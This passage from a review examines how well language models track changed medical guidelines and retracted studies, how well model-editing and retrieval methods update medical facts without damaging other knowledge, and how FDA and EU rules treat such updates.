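Retrieval alone made these two small models contradict themselves more often, although it found the right recommendation for 92% of scenarios. Altered advice shares most of its wording with the current version, so a model may take the retrieved text as support for the altered advice. Preference training alone barely helped Llama-3-8B (43%). Combining retrieval with preference training worked best on all three models that received both, but they had trained on the same 195 pairs that the scenarios tested. The result shows that they could apply recommendations they had memorized, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle advice outside that list.

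### Which recommendation held when?

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built TempoMed-Bench from real changes in medical guidelines. They collected successive versions of guidelines by the same organization on the same topic. Language models then extracted and checked 721 differences between versions and turned each into a multiple-choice question. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other plausible answers and "I don't know".

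GPT-4.1 chose the current recommendation for 71.1% of questions and the outdated one for 16.9%. GPT-5 did about as well (70.7% and 15.1%). Llama-3.1-8B chose the outdated recommendation for 25.3%. As in the Cochrane test, accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines rather than dropping suddenly at a model's training cutoff.

The models' accuracy on questions about what earlier guidelines recommended was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. A model that does not account for the year in the question will give today's advice, which is the wrong answer. This matters more for a researcher judging whether past care followed the guidelines of its time than for a patient who needs treatment now.

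Another test asked models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from one to the other at the right time in 3.6% of cases, and its answers followed no consistent pattern in 78%. The test is very strict, because each case needs 54 answers. A model that was right 98% of the time would get all 54 right in only about a third of cases, if its errors were independent. To be scored as correct, the model must also agree with the older advice in years before the older guideline came out.

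### Do newer models with search catch up?

Giving a model the right document helps a lot. Less than a week after WHO published its hepatitis B guideline, Siepmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 about five fictional patients for whom the guideline had changed the recommended treatment. Seven physicians judged its advice consistent with the new guideline 51% of the time without the document and 91% of the time with it. The test was small and GPT-4 is now old, but the physicians' ratings make it a useful check.

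Letting a model find the document itself is less reliable. Guan and colleagues connected two models to ToolUniverse and Biomni, systems that can search the medical literature:

| Model | Search system | Correct on current guidelines | Correct on earlier guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
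| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

In one failure, the model found the right guideline but also collected web pages that conflicted with it, and then answered incorrectly.

Even with the right text in the prompt, a model can lose part of a recommendation. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 real guideline revisions. They gave 14 models the old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline, and GPT-5 judged the recommendations that the models wrote. These are four of the results:

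| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, left out or distorted part of the change more than a fifth of the time. Few of these failures came from repeating old advice. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content, and telling the model to prioritize the new evidence cut that to 4.3%. The instruction hardly affected how often it included the whole change (59.3%). Common errors included dropping an important condition, misstating the strength of the advice and applying it to the wrong patients. Longer recommendations were harder to reproduce in full.

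GPT-5 also extracted and verified the revisions, so its mistakes could affect both the questions and the scores. Two clinicians therefore assessed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers. They were slightly stricter than GPT-5, judging that 52.0% of these answers included the whole change, while GPT-5 judged that 57.3% did.

Tests on patient cases also suggest that outdated knowledge is only part of the problem. In *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which uses cases that physicians answered in online medical communities, 84% of 38 models did worse on cases newer than their training data. They may have done better on the older cases partly because they had already seen them. Retrieval recovered much of the loss, but 35% to 48% of errors came from failing to fit medical knowledge to the particular patient.

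Search also can't find a recommendation that hasn't been written yet. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* tested whether models could predict an update to a lymphoma guideline before its publication. The models were only 37% to 40% accurate, although the trial results were already public.

### Retracted studies

A model may have learned from an article long before the journal retracted it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction across 34,070 sound articles.

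Online tools also had trouble with retracted articles. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*) asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three tools designed for researchers did not answer all five correctly for any article, and they cited 6 to 8 of the 15 without a warning in overviews of a topic.

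A knowledge graph could make this easier to fix because, unlike a model's weights, it can record the study behind each triple. If a journal retracted a study, a program could list every triple that depended on it, and an expert could check whether other evidence still supported each one.

### From wrong answers to patients

None of these studies observed patient care, so they can't show how often outdated advice from a model harms someone. For such advice to cause harm, a doctor or patient has to ask about something that has changed, believe the wrong answer and act on it. The benchmarks also focus on advice that has changed, so GPT-5's 15% rate of outdated answers on TempoMed-Bench doesn't mean 15% of its everyday medical answers are out of date.

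Many incomplete answers would do no harm. Clinicians in the ChronoEvo study found 144 answers incomplete and judged 61 of them clinically incorrect. The other 83 left out part of the revision but were consistent with the new guideline. Repeating an old verdict of "not enough information" is probably also less dangerous than recommending a treatment since found to be harmful.

Doctors also fall behind changes in medical knowledge, so it is fair to compare models with the advice patients would otherwise get. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study in Kenya, clinicians' written answers averaged 2.86 for agreement with guidelines, compared with 4.25 to 4.72 for the language models. However, those were also test cases, and a clinician seeing a patient can ask questions and look things up.

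To measure harm, researchers would have to follow decisions about real patients after a guideline changes. For hepatitis B, they could compare how often patients with raised liver enzymes and between 2,000 and 20,000 units of virus went untreated when their doctors consulted a model and when their doctors did not.

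## Can medical facts be updated without harming other medical knowledge?

Correcting an outdated medical answer is useful only if the model can apply the correction and still answer other medical questions correctly. In tests on medical facts, weight editing often fails at both, and it tends to damage medical knowledge before other knowledge.

### Rare facts and facts with several answers

Yi and colleagues took 102,167 triples with 21 kinds of relation from SNOMED CT and called the dataset CliKT. They edited these facts into two models trained mainly on biomedical papers, BioGPT-Large and BioMedLM, and four general ones, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. About 81% of the test triples were rare. The table compares them with the most popular triples, whose subject and object appear together in at least 1,000 PubMed documents:

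| Method | Facts | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Rare | 98.0% | 68.4% | 83.7% |
| ROME | Most popular | 98.7% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| MEMIT | Rare | 86.2% | 47.4% | 98.1% |
| MEMIT | Most popular | 89.9% | 50.0% | 97.4% |

ROME's edits carried over to rephrased questions slightly less often when the facts were rare. MEMIT disturbed other answers much less than ROME did, but more than half of its edits to rare facts failed when the question was rephrased.

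The difference between rare and popular facts may depend more on how many correct objects a fact has than on its rarity. Before editing, the models did about equally well on rare and popular facts that had only one correct object. They did worse on facts with several, which make up most of the rare group. BioMedLM's accuracy on rare facts was 42% higher, in relative terms, for those with one correct object than for those with several. After editing with ROME, the gap was still 16%.

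Part of the gap comes from scoring, because the test expects one particular object even when others are correct.

The edit itself is also a poor fit for such facts. Suppose a model is asked which disease is associated with hypertension, and gives heart disease a probability of 40%, stroke 30%, kidney disease 20% and everything else 10%. If a ROME edit raises kidney disease to 90%, only 10% is left for all other answers. If these keep their proportions, heart disease falls to 5% and stroke to just under 4%. The edit has succeeded by the usual measure, but the model is now much less likely to give two other correct answers.

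### Exam questions that models got wrong

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested edits on harder material. Their benchmark, MedEditBench, uses multiple-choice questions with written explanations from two collections. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedExQA covers neglected specialties such as occupational therapy. The researchers built a separate test for each model in four steps:

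1. The model answers each question with the explanation in its prompt. The researchers discard any question it still gets wrong, since the explanation may not support the official answer.
2. The model answers the remaining questions without the explanation. Those it gets wrong become the facts to edit.
3. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes new questions from the explanations. Some apply the same fact to a new clinical case, and others ask about something else.
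4. The model answers the new questions. The researchers keep the clinical cases it gets wrong, to measure generalization, and the other questions it gets right, to measure how much it retains.

Chen and colleagues removed all the exam questions on speech and language pathology because the explanations often contradicted the marked answers.

The questions average about 50 tokens, compared with 12 in ZsRE, and the clinical cases about 100. Edited models had to write out their reasoning before choosing an option. The researchers tested LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, AlphaEdit and AnyEdit, which breaks a long answer into pieces and edits them in turn. These are the results for single edits on MedMCQA:

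| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: errors corrected | New cases answered | Right answers kept | Llama 3.2 3B: corrected / kept | Qwen2.5 7B: corrected / kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% | 14.4% / 52.9% | 44.0% / 77.0% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% | 25.7% / 56.1% | 50.0% / 56.0% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% | 25.0% / 48.5% | 47.0% / 57.0% |
| GRACE | 36.0% | 29.2% | 80.7% | 26.7% / 93.0% | 23.0% / 69.0% |
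| AnyEdit | 36.6% | 25.5% | 78.9% | 23.0% / 78.1% | 26.0% / 83.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 32.6% / 77.5% | 51.0% / 64.0% |

AlphaEdit had the best balance on the larger Llama model, but it still corrected fewer than half of the model's errors, and the model lost 13% of its right answers. Scores on MedExQA were somewhat higher for Qwen, with LoRA correcting 66% of errors, but the MedExQA results appear to come from only 46 to 60 questions per model.

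### How much would change without an edit?

Each question has four options, and the test includes only questions that the model first got wrong. An edit that made the model guess at random would get about 25% of them right, and MEMIT's scores on the 8-billion-parameter Llama are barely higher than that. The retention test has the opposite bias because it includes only questions that the model first got right, sometimes by luck, and the model may miss some of these if anything about the prompt changes.

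GRACE's results on Qwen suggest how large these effects could be. The scores were the same (23% of errors corrected, 32% of new cases answered and 69% of right answers kept) whether the edit contained a short answer, a textbook explanation or a long argument. Chen and colleagues suspect that the scores didn't vary because of GRACE's limited radius. If the radius kept the edits from ever taking effect, these are the scores of an unedited Qwen on a repeat of the test.

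In that case, most of AlphaEdit's apparent damage to Qwen would be noise, since it kept 64% of right answers. Its real improvement would be about 28 percentage points, not 51. Retesting the unedited models under the same conditions would test this explanation.

### Writing in the reasons

An edit that supplies only the new answer gives a model little to reason from. In one example, a MEMIT edit was supposed to change a Llama model's answer about a dental material from amalgam to gold. The edited model kept reasoning towards amalgam and produced a self-contradictory argument.

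Chen and colleagues' remedy is self-generated rationale editing, or SGR-Edit. They give the model the question, the right answer and the reference explanation, and ask it to write a step-by-step argument for the answer. An editing method then writes this argument into the weights. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on MedMCQA were:

| Method | Content of the edit | Errors corrected | New cases answered | Right answers kept |
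|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Answer | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| AlphaEdit | Reference explanation | 54.7% | 33.5% | 79.5% |
| AlphaEdit | Model's own argument | 58.4% | 36.6% | 78.9% |
| LoRA | Answer | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| LoRA | Reference explanation | 54.7% | 46.0% | 72.7% |
| LoRA | Model's own argument | 66.5% | 50.3% | 70.8% |
| ROME | Answer | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| ROME | Reference explanation | 45.3% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
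| ROME | Model's own argument | 52.8% | 44.7% | 66.7% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 11.3% is the percentage-point rise in the average of the three measures for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The gain was 7.7 points on the larger Llama and 6.3 on Qwen. These figures are averages across methods, and the methods differed widely. On the smaller Llama, LoRA gained 24 points and AlphaEdit only 3.

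With AlphaEdit on the larger Llama, the longer edits also reduced retained knowledge by almost 8 points. All three methods in the table produced smaller gains on new clinical cases than on the original questions. This may be because the arguments often include reasons why each wrong option is wrong, so an edit can add information about one exam question along with the medical fact behind it.

A model that writes its own training material could introduce new errors. In samples of 46 to 100 arguments per model and dataset, DeepSeek-V3 and human checkers found invented claims in at most 4%. Editing with arguments written by DeepSeek-V3 usually worked slightly better, but Chen and colleagues prefer self-generated ones because a hospital can produce them without sending its data to an outside company.

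For the aspirin advice, an argument could include the reason for the age limits. The model might then apply the advice sensibly to a patient the edit didn't describe. MedEditBench's clinical cases test something similar, and the best result on them in the table is only 50%.

The results also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote out its reasoning first, AlphaEdit's short-answer edits corrected 44% of errors and the model kept 87% of its right answers. When it had to choose an option immediately, the edits corrected 62% of errors, but the model kept only 65% of its right answers. Writing out its reasoning seems to have led the model back to older knowledge, which helped when that knowledge was correct but undid the edit when it was wrong.

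### Medical knowledge suffers first

Chen and colleagues also made up to 100 medical edits in a row. LoRA, one of the best methods for single edits, fell to almost zero accuracy after 50 to 100 edits. AlphaEdit stayed accurate longest, and edits containing the model's own arguments stayed accurate longer than the other two kinds.

To measure damage beyond the edited facts, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and scored eight health-related subjects separately. The table shows accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, edited with long arguments:

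| Edits | AlphaEdit, medical | AlphaEdit, other subjects | MEMIT, medical | MEMIT, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.7% | 60.5% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 60.1% | 42.3% | 57.0% |
| 50 | 60.7% | 59.3% | 22.8% | 25.8% |

After 20 MEMIT edits, the model's accuracy had fallen by 21 percentage points on medical subjects and by fewer than 4 on other subjects. After 50, it was no better than chance on both. The collapse came much sooner than in the test by Ren and colleagues, where MEMIT was still reliable after 500 edits. The length of the edits can't fully explain the collapse, because 50 MEMIT edits with short answers did about as much damage.

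AlphaEdit also harmed medical knowledge more than other knowledge. After 100 edits, both Llama models had lost more than 9 points on medical subjects and about 3 on the rest. This is probably because medical questions produce keys similar to those of the edited facts, so the same weight change affects them more.

General tests can miss this damage completely. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen's score on medical subjects had fallen by 28 points, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had risen from 81.9% to 83.6%, and its general trivia score had also improved.

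MEMIT's damage was easier to notice. After 50 edits, both Llama models scored zero on mathematics and trivia and often produced strings of random punctuation.

### Other facts about the same drug

An earlier method, MedLaSA, tried to protect related medical facts by adjusting each layer separately. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models*, added a LoRA adapter to every layer, so that the layer's output becomes

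h = W₀x + (α/r)·BAx

The number α controls how strongly the adapter acts, and r is its rank. For each question, causal tracing estimates each layer's contribution to the answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program sets the layer's α in proportion to that score. If the maximum α is 24 and two layers score 1 and 0.25, their adapters get 24 and 6. The edit should therefore have less effect on questions that depend on different layers.

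Xu and colleagues built their test from a graph of drugs, diseases and side effects. They replaced true objects with false ones, for example by changing a side effect of the malaria drug primaquine from nausea to stinging. The graph also supplied related facts that should stay the same. These are the results for ChatDoctor-7B, a medical model based on Llama:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Facts with the same subject unchanged | Facts with the same object unchanged |
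|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 72.0% | 71.9% | 91.9% | 93.5% |
| ROME | 72.7% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 92.3% |
| MEMIT | 82.2% | 82.0% | 62.1% | 94.6% |
| MedLaSA | 72.4% | 70.8% | 95.2% | 96.2% |

ROME and MEMIT changed more than a third of the answers about the same subject, as expected, since both methods attach an edit to the subject's key. Editing a model to add a new side effect of a drug might therefore also change its answer about what the drug treats.

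MedLaSA's apparent success on this problem is poor evidence of how well it would protect other facts in practice. In *MedREK*, Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a serious flaw in the test. MedLaSA runs causal tracing on the rephrased and unrelated test questions in advance, then looks up each question's adapter settings when it arrives. In a clinic, nobody knows the questions beforehand, or the expected answers that causal tracing also needs.

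### Looking up an edit in a medical store

MedREK, which Xia and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, leaves the model's weights unchanged and retrieves edits from a store. Medical facts are hard to retrieve because many are worded almost identically. When asked which drug interacts with clofedanol, an earlier system called RECIPE retrieved a stored fact about camostat, a different drug. In larger batches of edits, up to 51% of RECIPE's stored keys were very similar to at least one other key.

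MedREK converts each stored subject and relation into a vector, and passes incoming questions through the same small network, so that a question and its matching fact should end up close together. The object is left out of the key because it could attract unrelated questions. The system also learns a reference vector, called a prototype, that acts as a threshold. MedREK uses the closest stored fact only if

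question · fact > question · prototype

For example, if a question about clofedanol scores 0.8 with the stored fact about clofedanol, 0.7 with the one about camostat and 0.5 with the prototype, MedREK uses the clofedanol fact. If a question about infant development scores at most 0.3 with any stored fact and 0.5 with the prototype, the model answers without using a stored fact.

Another small network turns the retrieved fact into three or eight learned vectors, which go in front of the question in place of the fact's text.

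Xia and colleagues tested MedREK on MedVersa, a new dataset covering 20 medical subjects. The edits are deliberately false, such as replacing biotin with thiamine as the treatment for a metabolic disorder. The results for Meditron-7B, a medical model based on Llama 2, were:

| Method | Edits at once | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 1 | 70.0% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
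| MEMIT | 100 | 70.3% | 49.2% | 89.7% |
| RECIPE | 1 | 57.9% | 57.4% | 99.0% |
| RECIPE | 100 | 57.9% | 57.4% | 84.2% |
| MedREK | 1 | 74.5% | 70.5% | 100% |
| MedREK | 100 | 74.5% | 70.5% | 99.5% |

MedREK did as well with 100 edits as with one, apart from a tiny loss of locality, but it still failed to produce about a quarter of the new answers. Apparently the learned vectors don't always convey the fact strongly enough. Faulty retrieval is probably not the reason, because on a cleaned version of the drug dataset, MedREK found the right fact for 99.7% of edit questions, yet the model gave the new answer to only 78% of them.

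Xia and colleagues didn't compare MedREK with a system that puts the retrieved fact into the prompt as ordinary text. That comparison would show whether the learned vectors have any advantage. The locality questions are also fairly easy because, although they come from the same medical subject as the edit, they often concern something quite different.

### Models that read medical images

Editing is no safer in models that interpret medical images. Xu, Wang and colleagues tested six models on 6,987 image questions in *MedMKEB*. Fine-tuning the last layer of the medical model LLaVA-Med taught it 95% of the new answers but left only 3% of its answers about unrelated images unchanged. In *MultiMedEdit* (2025), later published as *MultiMedBench*, Wen, Chen and colleagues found that putting a correction in the prompt worked well for the edited question but interfered with unrelated tasks. LoRA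 scored 90% on one model and 19% on another. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* introduced M³Bench, which has 16,276 questions and more realistic tests, such as whether an edit based on one scan causes errors about the same patient's next scan. LoRA again made edits reliably but damaged other answers. BalancEdit, which stores edits separately, had the best overall balance on most models. All the methods had trouble with follow-up scans and with images showing several abnormalities.

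### Further training on medical text

A developer can also update a model's medical knowledge broadly by continuing to train it on new papers and clinical notes. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 in *Me LLaMA*, and compared how much their models and other medical models had forgotten. A fifth of their training text was general, a form of replay, and the resulting models improved on both general and medical tests. PMC-LLaMA, an earlier model trained on about 19 parts of biomedical text to one part of general text, got worse on both. The models, all now old, also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the mixture caused the difference.

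A language model for drug analysis showed losses of only about 0.4% to 1.5% after further training, its developers reported. A small average loss is encouraging, but many individual answers can change without moving the average much. If a model loses 50 right answers out of 1,000 and gains 45 others, its score falls by only half a percentage point. Developers would need to compare answers from before and after training, question by question, to detect collateral corruption.

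Further training is also an imprecise way to correct one recommendation. New papers will mention the 2022 aspirin advice but may also describe the 2016 advice, and the developer can't easily control which the model gives.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. If a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, it normally has to submit the device for review again. This would be slow for a model that needs frequent updates. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalized in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can get certain changes authorized in advance. A plan has three parts:

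- A description of the planned changes
- A protocol for making and testing them, including how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, judge its performance and release the update
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect each other

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol, each update passes the agreed tests, and the device keeps its intended use.

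A plan for a device that advises on preventive drugs might let the manufacturer update a recommendation whenever the task force revises it. The protocol could require tests of the new advice, of rephrased questions and patient cases, and of medical answers that should stay the same. The last group would need to be large. If 300 previously correct answers all stay correct, the manufacturer can be about 95% confident that the update breaks fewer than 1% of such answers, assuming the questions are a random sample of those the device will face. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, about 3,000 answers would all have to stay correct.

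AlphaEdit would fail a test this strict, given its losses after 100 edits. A retrieval system would be easier to fit into a plan, because the manufacturer could show exactly which text had changed and restore the old version if something went wrong. The manufacturer would still have to test whether the model finds the new text and follows all the conditions in it.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale, a category that can include medical devices. If the provider specified a change in advance and documented it for the original assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment.

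The FDA's rules depend on what a product is intended to do. Software sold to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, although US law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A general chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because people ask it about their health. Its developer can therefore change its answers about aspirin without an FDA-authorized plan, and the FDA's guidance doesn't require the developer to check whether other medical answers have become worse.
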